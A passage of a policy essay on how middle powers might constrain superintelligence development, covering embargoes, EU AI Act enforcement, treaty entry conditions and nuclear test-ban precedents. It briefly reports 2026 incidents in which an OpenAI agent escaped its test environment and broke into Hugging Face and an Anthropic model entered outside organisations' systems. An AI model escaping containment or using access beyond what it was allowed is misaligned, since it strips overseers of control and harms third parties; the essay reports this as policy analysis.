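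Military protection may matter more than technology. American forces are stationed in Japan and South Korea, the Netherlands is in NATO, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help to deter a Chinese invasion. A Taiwanese government that embargoed both superpowers would turn its main protector against it without winning over Beijing. It is hard to imagine a government doing that, however worried it was about superintelligence.

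Embargoes also weaken over time. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts how Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. The United States would have far more money to do the same. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws similar lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A group enforcing controls against the United States would lack the American leadership that CoCom had throughout.

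Brookings advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as leverage, since that would invite a confrontation. A total embargo would invite one, and the group might find it easier to attach conditions to its sales. ASML and TSMC could keep supplying American companies on condition that large buyers register their chips and let inspectors see how they use them. Buyers would have less reason to build a rival supply chain than under an embargo, and suppliers would keep their revenue. But Washington might still refuse the conditions, and the suppliers' governments would then have to decide whether to stop the sales.

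### Import bans and the ozone precedent

The best precedent for trade measures against outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties agreed to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and later to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party that could show it was following the rules could ask for an exemption. South Korea, which had been expanding its own production, joined in 1992, partly to avoid these restrictions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

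The protocol's drafters also considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards that electronics companies had used them to clean. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way.

An AI agreement would meet the same limit sooner. Members could stop selling chips to outsiders and block paid access to foreign models by acting against cloud companies and card payments. But cars designed with an American model, and software written by one, look the same as any others. Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, because anyone can copy them and there may be no seller to punish. Outsiders could keep earning money from AI through ordinary exports unless members were willing to restrict almost all trade with them.

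The United States also supported the Montreal Protocol from the beginning, and industry soon had substitutes for the banned chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the middle-power plan cites as a precedent, is better evidence that trade rules can influence the United States. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it four days before it took effect.

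That success depended on the sacrifice being small. The United States had helped write the convention and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. American AI companies would lose foreign sales by staying outside an AI agreement, but a halt would stop their main line of research. Trade measures would therefore be more likely to persuade them to accept testing or reporting rules than a halt.

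The later penalties would cost much more. In 2024 the rich democracies in the table and India together bought about half of American goods exports, worth about $1 trillion, or 3.5 percent of American GDP. They bought almost a third of Chinese goods exports, worth about 6 percent of Chinese GDP. Losing these markets would hurt either country, though exporters would find other buyers for some of the goods. But five American companies alone expect to make capital investments worth more than 2 percent of American GDP in 2026, much of it for AI. A government might accept an embargo if it expected superintelligence to determine who leads the world.

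When the plan came out, critics argued that if American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away, they will accept enormous losses for a chance at decisive advantage. The drafters largely agreed. They hope to gather members early, while diplomatic and economic pressure may still be enough, and they think harsh economic measures could at least slow a superpower's programme later.

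### What European law already requires of American companies

The European Union's AI Act already applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). American developers therefore have legal duties in Europe that neither Trump nor the Senate has approved.

The act's strictest duties cover general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, ten times the amount at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act does not limit how capable a model may become.

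A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells companies how they can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and show that they comply by other means.

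The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

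Other parts of the act will come later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

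The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the riskiest models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

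By October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

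Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers say it does not, because it exempts research. The European Commission says that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the European market, but a company might never sell its most dangerous model in Europe, or anywhere. If the lawyers are right, European law does not cover a superintelligence project that a company keeps inside its own laboratory, which is the kind of project a halt would have to stop.

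The AI Office is also small. Its new enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is setting up an EU capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity, but does not expect it to be working until 2027.

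### Whether European rules spread

Researchers disagree about how far the act changes what companies do outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. Christoph argues that AI companies can comply differently in each market. European privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, which left them no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs is likely to follow them worldwide rather than pay for a separate European version.

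Both can be right about different duties. A developer can easily confine paperwork to Europe, but a test for dangerous abilities, or a change in training to remove such an ability, applies to every copy of the model. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that could process images. Withholding a product would be less attractive if Japan, South Korea, Britain and India had the same requirements.

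Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Most of the public bodies that test models have no power to act on what they find. The prohibitions mostly cover how people use AI rather than what a system can do, so officials usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred.

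The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers should try to constrain frontier developers through domestic law. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that foreign technology rules once worked because few politicians in Washington paid attention to them. Now that AI is a central American interest, he says, enforcing such rules is politically risky, and middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI.

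The American response to European technology law supports part of this argument. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. That December the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, an architect of the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act the following August, when it took up its powers and sent its requests to American companies. A large fine or a sales ban would be a harder test of its resolve, and it has imposed neither on a frontier developer under the act.

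### Pressure on one member at a time

Critics of the 2025 plan objected that the United States could threaten or reward members separately until enough of them left. Brookings lists some ways the US government could discourage countries from taking part in even a much milder project. It could put conditions on chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its defence relationships to put pressure on them.

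Members are far from equally exposed to punishment by a superpower. Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth about 18 percent of its GDP in 2024, so an American embargo would be a disaster for Canada but only a serious nuisance for the United States. The plan's promise to act in unison spreads the blame among the members, but a superpower could still single out some of them for punishment.

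Members could instead share the cost of a superpower's retaliation. Suppose a superpower can impose total losses of 90 on ten equal members. If it punishes all of them equally, each loses 9. If it punishes only one, that member loses 90 and has a strong reason to leave. But if each of the other nine pays the target 9, its loss falls to 9, the same as everyone else's, and the superpower gains nothing by singling it out. The EU took a step in this direction in 2023 with a law that lets it respond jointly when a foreign government tries to coerce a member state. However, a fund could not make up for some losses, such as the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea.

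The plan's drafters accepted that the first version did not address this objection. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but Barrett's doubt about threats that hurt everyone applies here too, especially if the remaining members hoped the defector would return.

Their more convincing answer was about motives. They thought a government that joined for superficial reasons would be easy to lure away, but one whose leaders believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, or that even the best outcome would leave the United States in control of their country, would be much harder to tempt. On this account, the agreement depends less on its penalties than on what members' leaders believe. Few governments have yet expressed such beliefs, and most are still trying to get more AI.

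### Bargaining with Washington instead

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, recommends almost the opposite strategy for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, though it thinks China could beat them. It therefore argues that middle powers should help the United States to win and in return insist on lasting access to the best models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

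Middle powers could strengthen their position by building secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, and by buying large stakes in those companies. They should also keep the option of turning to China. If Washington refused access, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, though Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

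If the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. They should also ask that any superintelligence be unable to help one country attack or take over another. Forethought concedes that such a guarantee would be very hard to verify, and that making it binding might require Americans to permanently give up political and military power to the AI.

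Chatham House describes a simpler version, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for access, security and lower costs, and puts no resources into alliances with other middle powers.

Bargaining has a clear advantage over the 2025 plan because a country can begin alone. It can also bring benefits at once. But it is another form of the Vassal's Wager, and events in 2026 have made that wager look worse. The Anthropic order temporarily cut off allies along with everyone else. The draft State Department letter on Pax Silica, in the version Brookings describes, does not mention China but warns signatories against "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. That wording could cover an independent agreement among middle powers as easily as China's organisation.

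The choice between the two strategies depends mainly on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If American developers can, a country with guaranteed access might do well, and one that joined an embargo would have made an enemy of the winner. If nobody can, access has no value, and new data centres and investment from allies would only bring the danger closer. A government that is unsure could bargain for access to today's models while making its help with future ones conditional on safety rules. It would still have to be willing to withhold something the United States wants, so the difficulties of using chips as leverage apply to bargaining too.

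### Smaller coalitions and a shared model

Other proposals would require much less of middle powers. Liu favours small, trusted groups in which each country contributes what it does best. Companies from France, Israel, the United States and Sweden, for example, each supply a different part of the technology that lets AI chips communicate by light. Liu hopes such mutual dependence would make coercion by a superpower less attractive. These groups are easier to form than a treaty among countries with a fifth of the world's population, but they are meant to secure supplies and would not restrain anyone's AI development.

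Governments are moving in this direction. In October 2026 Canada and the European Union launched an "Alliance for the Future", which covers supply chains, economic security and foreign policy (*Joint Statement*, 2026). Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, explains in *Canada's AI Playbook* that the country has also given up on a comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic computing capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues.

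A more ambitious idea is to build a frontier model together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training is expensive but happens only once, so countries could share the cost and then each run the model for their own people. The essay counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those 87 may now work for American companies, so the figure is a better measure of where researchers come from than of how many a joint project could hire.

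Money and chips are harder to find. The essay predicted five large European computing centres, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the EU did not open the competition to build up to seven of them until July 2026, and that the first should start operating around mid-2028. It estimates that even an effort limited to AI for industry and robots would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Brookings accepts that middle powers cannot match American spending even together, and recommends that they pool enough capacity to keep some choice and bargaining power.

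If it succeeded, a shared model project would also add a third competitor to the race that the 2025 plan is meant to halt, and its members would have reason to oppose any cap that kept them behind. A project that deliberately stayed below the frontier could avoid these problems. It could still train researchers and give safety teams a capable model whose weights they could study freely, and it would leave members less exposed if Washington cut off access again.

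### What the members could do for themselves

If neither the United States nor China ever joined, the members could still regulate AI development on their own territory. They could require a licence for large training runs, forbid the most dangerous ones and apply the same rules to foreign companies that rent their data centres. This would do little to delay superintelligence, because most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere. But it would keep developers from escaping stricter rules at home by moving to a member country, which would matter more if either superpower later adopted such rules.

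Middle powers could do more as customers. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Brookings wants European, Japanese and South Korean governments to commit part of their purchasing to one another's companies, but they could also use their purchasing to promote safety. If hospitals, ministries and armed forces in all these countries bought AI only from developers that allowed independent testing and reported serious incidents, an American company would have a commercial reason to agree, whatever its government thought of the treaty. Washington would find it harder to call this an attack on American companies if the same conditions applied to all developers. However, a company could meet the conditions for the models it sells and still keep a more dangerous one to itself.

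Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can close many of the gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. A first agreement could commit each member to legally require developers to test their models, adopt a common definition of a serious incident and create a legal right to share reports with the other members. Testing bodies could divide the work, with one concentrating on cyberattacks and another on biological weapons, and each would accept the others' results. These steps don't require India to join or the members to make up a fifth of the world's population.

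The members could also start inspecting one another. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 AI chips, enough for inspectors from Japan or Canada to practise counting chips and checking what the chips compute without seeing secret data. Mistakes during practice would do little harm, and the inspectors would have a tested method to offer if the United States or China ever agreed to let them in.

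## Whether a partial agreement can do harm, and how entry rules limit it

Some critics argue that an AI agreement without both the United States and China could leave the world worse off than no agreement, even if it covers only seemingly harmless steps such as shared tests and practice inspections among middle powers. It could hand the lead to reckless developers, reassure people too much, split the world into camps or distract from a deal between the two countries, in their view.

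### Careful developers slow down and others don't

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a halt but acknowledges that if only some countries join its plan, the most responsible developers will slow down while reckless ones race ahead. That would raise the odds of catastrophe or war, and members would then need increasingly intrusive countermeasures. The argument assumes that member countries have developers near the frontier, that these developers are more careful than those outside, and that it matters who builds the most dangerous models first.

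An agreement among middle powers does not meet the first assumption, because its members have no leading developer to slow down. If China joined without the United States, the leading developers would still be American, as they are now. The objection therefore applies mainly if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't.

In that case, the objection depends on a Chinese project being more dangerous than an American one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if they do and 40 percent if a Chinese project does. The overall risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 percent. If an American halt cut the chance of America being first to 30 percent, the risk would rise to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34 percent. Safety researchers would have to use the delay to cut both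 projects' risks by about 35 percent to bring the overall risk back to 22 percent. If the two projects were equally dangerous, which one came first would not affect the risk, and any safety gained from the delay would be a net benefit.

Nobody has good evidence on how large the difference in care is. Researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards, but the escapes from test environments that European regulators took up in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies may just disclose more of their incidents.

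The MIRI team would answer this objection by denying chips to countries outside the treaty, which would work against most countries but only partly against China. A treaty can also address the objection by binding nobody until the rival has joined, or by letting members speed up again when the rival gets too close.

### False reassurance

A government could sign a treaty on incident reports, announce that it had dealt with the dangers of AI and then face less pressure to do anything harder. This does harm only if the public believes the announcement and the treaty displaces a stronger measure that had a real chance of being adopted.

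The Kyoto Protocol partly fits this pattern. It probably did not lower global emissions, which no one could have learned from its members' compliance alone. But governments kept negotiating, and they concluded the Paris Agreement ten years after Kyoto took effect.

Two economic models suggest that weak agreements are often worth having. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) assumes that countries can renegotiate in every period and cannot make long-term commitments. Members of a small, weak agreement abandon it at the first opportunity because the next round may produce a better one, while members of a large, effective agreement keep it. A lasting agreement can therefore follow a series of short-lived failures.

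This only works if countries are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. If they think another good agreement would be easy to get, they will leave the one they have and hope to free-ride on the next. If they instead think a good agreement is out of reach, they will settle for a mediocre one. A mediocre AI treaty might then survive for years, and the false reassurance it gives could do real damage.

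Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, vary how much weight each member must give to the other members' welfare. Demanding agreements attract few members. Looser ones attract more and produce more welfare overall, even though they end sooner. In this model, though, every contribution adds to the total. That fits incident reporting, but a halt to superintelligence with many members and weak commitments might achieve nothing.

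An expiry date would make it harder for a mediocre treaty to linger, since members would have to defend it to renew it. The secretariat could also publish a yearly estimate of how much of the world's frontier training happens outside the treaty's rules. A high figure, such as 95 percent, would make it hard for ministers to claim that the problem was solved.

### Two camps

An agreement led by one frontier power may look to the other like an alliance against it. Other countries would then have to choose sides, and each camp would write rules to suit its own companies. Merging the two sets of rules later would be harder than starting with one set.

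Camps are already forming without a treaty, around Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A treaty could make this worse if it required one camp to withhold chips or models from the other. Fehl and Thimm observed in 2019 that countries were turning to small, informal arrangements instead of universal treaties. This gave governments more freedom to cooperate with whoever was willing, but managing so many separate arrangements took more political leadership, which was already scarce.

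A treaty is less like an alliance if any state can join on the same conditions, members may also belong to other organisations, and restrictions end when a country accepts inspection. The NPT is an encouraging precedent because its text kept a place for China as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and China eventually joined. The drafters of an AI treaty could likewise reserve a seat on its governing council for the absent power and give it observer status until it joined. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss an agreement of middle powers as the other's project, but the agreement would lose that advantage if it threatened both of them with an embargo.

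### Washington and Beijing first, or everyone else

The remaining objection is that a partial agreement would take up leaders' limited attention, when a deal between the United States and China would achieve far more than anything other countries could agree on. The two had about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, according to the essay on the OECD's policy site. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than fifty can.

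Nuclear test-ban talks are a precedent for starting with the leading countries. In July 1963, after years of failed talks on a complete ban, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened it to all countries, and about a hundred governments signed within months. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the two countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing had stopped long before then.

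Under this approach, nothing happens until both leaders want a deal, and Trump and Xi have not agreed to any limits on AI development. A two-power deal would also eventually need the other countries in the chip supply chain, which would have had no say in its terms.

A partial agreement takes little effort away from talks between the United States and China, because a Canadian or Japanese diplomat working on shared safety tests would not otherwise be negotiating between Trump and Xi. In nuclear testing, both approaches are running at once. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. The worldwide test-ban treaty has been stalled for thirty years, yet the organisation set up under it collects much of the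 public data that the two governments argue about.

Partial agreements could compete with a deal between the United States and China in two ways. Either power could point to its own group of partners as proof that it was already doing enough. A wider agreement that threatened embargoes could also damage talks between the two powers, or lead them to cooperate against it. An agreement on testing methods, incident reports and inspection techniques carries little of that risk, and the two powers could borrow from it if they later negotiated their own.

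### Why states accept a treaty that might never start

An entry condition protects careful states most directly. Under this clause, the treaty binds nobody until certain states, or a set number or share of states, have ratified it. The NPT, the Kyoto Protocol and the 2025 plan for middle powers all have one, in different forms. It is less obvious why a state that hopes to free-ride would agree to such a clause.

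Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, 2009) model this as a three-stage game. States first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to join, and finally decide how much to do. Not all states join, but the minimum keeps the agreement stable, which would explain why most environmental treaties have such a clause.

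Barrett's ten-state example shows how a minimum number of ratifications changes the incentives. Each state's restraint is worth 1 to every state and costs the state itself 3.5. Without an entry condition, the agreement stops at four members. If it takes effect only when all ten have ratified, a state that joins gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A state that stays out gets nothing, because the treaty then doesn't bind the other nine and the state can't free-ride on their restraint. Each state has a reason to join because its choice decides whether there is an agreement at all.

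A lower minimum also works, but states will argue over who has to join. With a minimum of eight, each of the eight members gets 4.5 and each of the two outsiders gets 8. The total gain from a minimum of m members is m × (10 − 3.5), or 6.5m, so states that did not know whether they would be members would all prefer the highest minimum they could realistically reach.

An entry condition helps even more when the aim is weakest-link, such as a halt to superintelligence. A state willing to stop only if the others do can ratify without risk. Its legislature can vote before its rival's does, and its companies can't complain that they alone must slow down.

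Barrett's doubt about empty threats applies here too. If nine states had ratified, they would do better to drop the condition than to abandon the treaty, and a tenth state that expects this will stay out. The condition therefore has to be hard to change, but then one state that refuses to join can block the treaty permanently.

### Naming states or setting a share

The simplest entry condition for an AI treaty would name the United States and China, which would give each a veto. Drafters could avoid naming them by requiring ratification by states with a set share of the world's AI computing power, but the effect may be the same. A state with s percent of that power can block any treaty that requires more than 100 − s percent. If the United States has 75 percent, China 15 and everyone else 10, the United States can block any treaty with a threshold above 25 percent, and China can block any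 with a threshold above 85.

| Entry condition | Can it start without the United States? | Without China? | Without either? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both powers named | No | No | No |
| 90 percent of compute | No | No | No |
| 60 percent of compute | No | Yes | No |
| 20 percent of compute | Yes, if China and half of the rest join | Yes | No |
| 8 percent of compute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nearly everyone else joins |

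A share singles out no country and gives governments less of a grievance than a list does, but it is harder to measure. Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips, and drafters would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American. They would also need a fixed reference date. Kyoto used 1990 emissions, so governments could work out in advance who could block it. If AI shares were recalculated each year, countries could gain or lose a veto. With a threshold of 80 percent, the treaty could start without China on today's figures, but not if China's share rose to 25 percent before enough states had ratified.

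Requiring every state on a long list to ratify a treaty is much riskier than requiring every state on a short one. Suppose a treaty names 44 states and each has an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying. The chance that all 44 ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because governments wait for one another. Negotiators adopted a list of 44 states in 1996.

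### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. Governments began negotiating it in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the treaty enters into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors.

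Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt argued hardest for this rule. The list covered all five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that other countries were trying to force it to join, and refused to accept the text. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks in Geneva ended without consensus and supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The vote was 158 to three.

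The United States and China both signed on the first day, 24 September 1996, and neither has ratified. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, so even a simple majority was missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine named states that now stand in the way:

| Position | States |
| --- | --- |
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
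| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the total to 179, but it made no legal difference because Tonga is not on the list.

Several of the nine are waiting for others to act. Pakistan has promised to sign once India does, and Egypt and Israel tie their ratification to a wider peace in the Middle East, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Many analysts believe that China is waiting for the United States. Russia justified its reversal in 2023 by citing America's failure to ratify. An entry condition should reassure each state that the others will be bound too, but when so many states must ratify, each holdout can also use the others as an excuse.

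Carlson (2019) considers three ways around the CTBT's list of 44: a new treaty, an amendment and a waiver. A new treaty would need every willing state to ratify again. The CTBT's amendment procedure applies only after the treaty enters into force, so it can't be used to bring the treaty into force. A waiver would let willing states begin among themselves, but it would bind them without binding the states that worried them most.

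Latin American governments avoided this problem in their 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region, which let cautious states protect themselves without holding up the others. The treaty was to take effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had accepted related promises, but any state could waive those conditions for itself. By 1969 it was in force among eleven states. Brazil ratified without using the waiver and was not bound until 1994, when its rival Argentina also joined.

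### What the test ban achieved anyway

More than 2,000 nuclear explosions took place before the treaty, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Since the treaty opened for signature, the only known tests have been by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The treaty explains only part of the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. There is stronger evidence that the treaty influenced France and China, which both held a last series of tests during the talks and stopped in 1996. Stopping also suited the United States. It had run more tests than all other countries combined and had the best computers for simulating new ones, so a general pause protected its lead. An AI cap that held every country at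 its current level might appeal to American leaders for the same reason and put off Chinese leaders, although AI has no equivalent of old test results that stay useful for decades.

The treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. The signatories created a preparatory commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, which began building stations straight away. The CTBTO (2026) reports that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were running in February 2026. They detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can identify an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

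AI inspectors could start work in the same way, as soon as governments had signed, but they would learn less about countries outside the treaty. A seismic station in Norway or Kazakhstan can detect a nuclear test in a country that hasn't joined the test-ban treaty, while a training run sends out no signal of that kind. Outside members' territory, AI inspectors would depend mostly on satellite images, power use, sales records and informants.

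The network also depends on governments continuing to fund it. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that a shortage of funds was threatening the monitoring.

### The testing disputes of 2025 and 2026

In late October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following month a UN committee passed a resolution supporting the CTBT by 168 votes to one, with three abstentions. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the United States cast the only vote against. The United States said that parts of the resolution conflicted with its policy or were under review, and that it was not currently seeking to ratify the treaty.

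In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes an assistant secretary of state who put the event at magnitude 2.75. China denied the charge, and its ambassador in Vienna argued that the monitoring network had found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

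Six days later the head of the CTBTO said its stations had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. Nobody could determine the cause with confidence from these data alone. The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might settle the matter, but only once it is in force. The United States and China have therefore each helped to block the inspections that could have confirmed the American accusation or cleared China.

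By October 2026 the United States had not carried out its threat to test. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, warned that an American test would probably set off a chain of tests by other countries. He urged the nuclear powers to agree on technical checks at their old test sites without waiting for entry into force. The site visits that the United States has proposed to China could serve that purpose. The United States is also working to improve its own detection of small nuclear explosions. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada for this research.

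The Lop Nur dispute shows how hard it is to settle accusations about activity near the limit of detection. Accusations that a training run slightly exceeded an AI treaty's cap would be at least as hard to settle, and a government that wanted to escape the treaty's limits could use one as its reason. If a treaty's strongest inspections start only when the last holdout ratifies, they are unavailable during the years when distrust is greatest.

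### Leaving when an outsider catches up

Entry conditions protect a state before it is bound, but afterwards it needs a way out if a holdout pulls ahead. Finke recommends a cap on training that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider damage to society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by the end of the term, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke concedes that with a fixed end date, developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

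Any party could also withdraw with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the agreement before the outsider can use the data centre, so Finke uses the fastest construction time so far rather than the 12 months in the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site. In a set of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. If no capable outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because states have used such clauses in contentious ways, as North Korea did with the NPT.

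With China outside the treaty, the trigger in Finke's scenario would already have happened on the day the treaty began. The notice period would then have to end before the United States lost its lead. A seven-month lead would last seven months if the United States halted completely, or 14 if it continued at half speed. The table gives the latest month in which the United States could announce its withdrawal and still be free of the treaty when China caught up.

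| Notice period | Where it comes from | Complete halt | Half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | NPT | Month 4 | Month 11 |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | Month 3 | Month 10 |
| 6 months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Month 1 | Month 8 |
| 12 months | MIRI draft | Too late from the start | Month 2 |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |

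These limits are generous, since a developer that restarts needs further months to train a new model. The MIRI draft's 12-month notice period makes sense if the United States and China are both members and each fears the other's sudden exit. No American president would accept it if China were not a member. But with a short notice period, members can leave almost as soon as they become nervous, and each departure makes the rest more nervous.

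Naval treaties offer a milder remedy than withdrawal. When France and Italy refused to accept the main limits in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the other powers added a clause that let a member build more ships if an outsider's construction threatened its security. That member had to tell the others how many it would build and why, and they could then expand in proportion. A successor treaty in 1936 had similar provisions. Japan stayed out and would not reveal its plans, so in 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The treaty survived for a while, but its members were building to keep pace with Japan.

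An AI treaty could let its cap rise in the same way if a non-party trained a model above it. Members would stay under common rules and inspection instead of leaving one by one. They would have to agree in advance on what evidence was enough to raise the cap, or the first disputed report would raise it for everyone.

### Duties that wait for a rival and duties that don't

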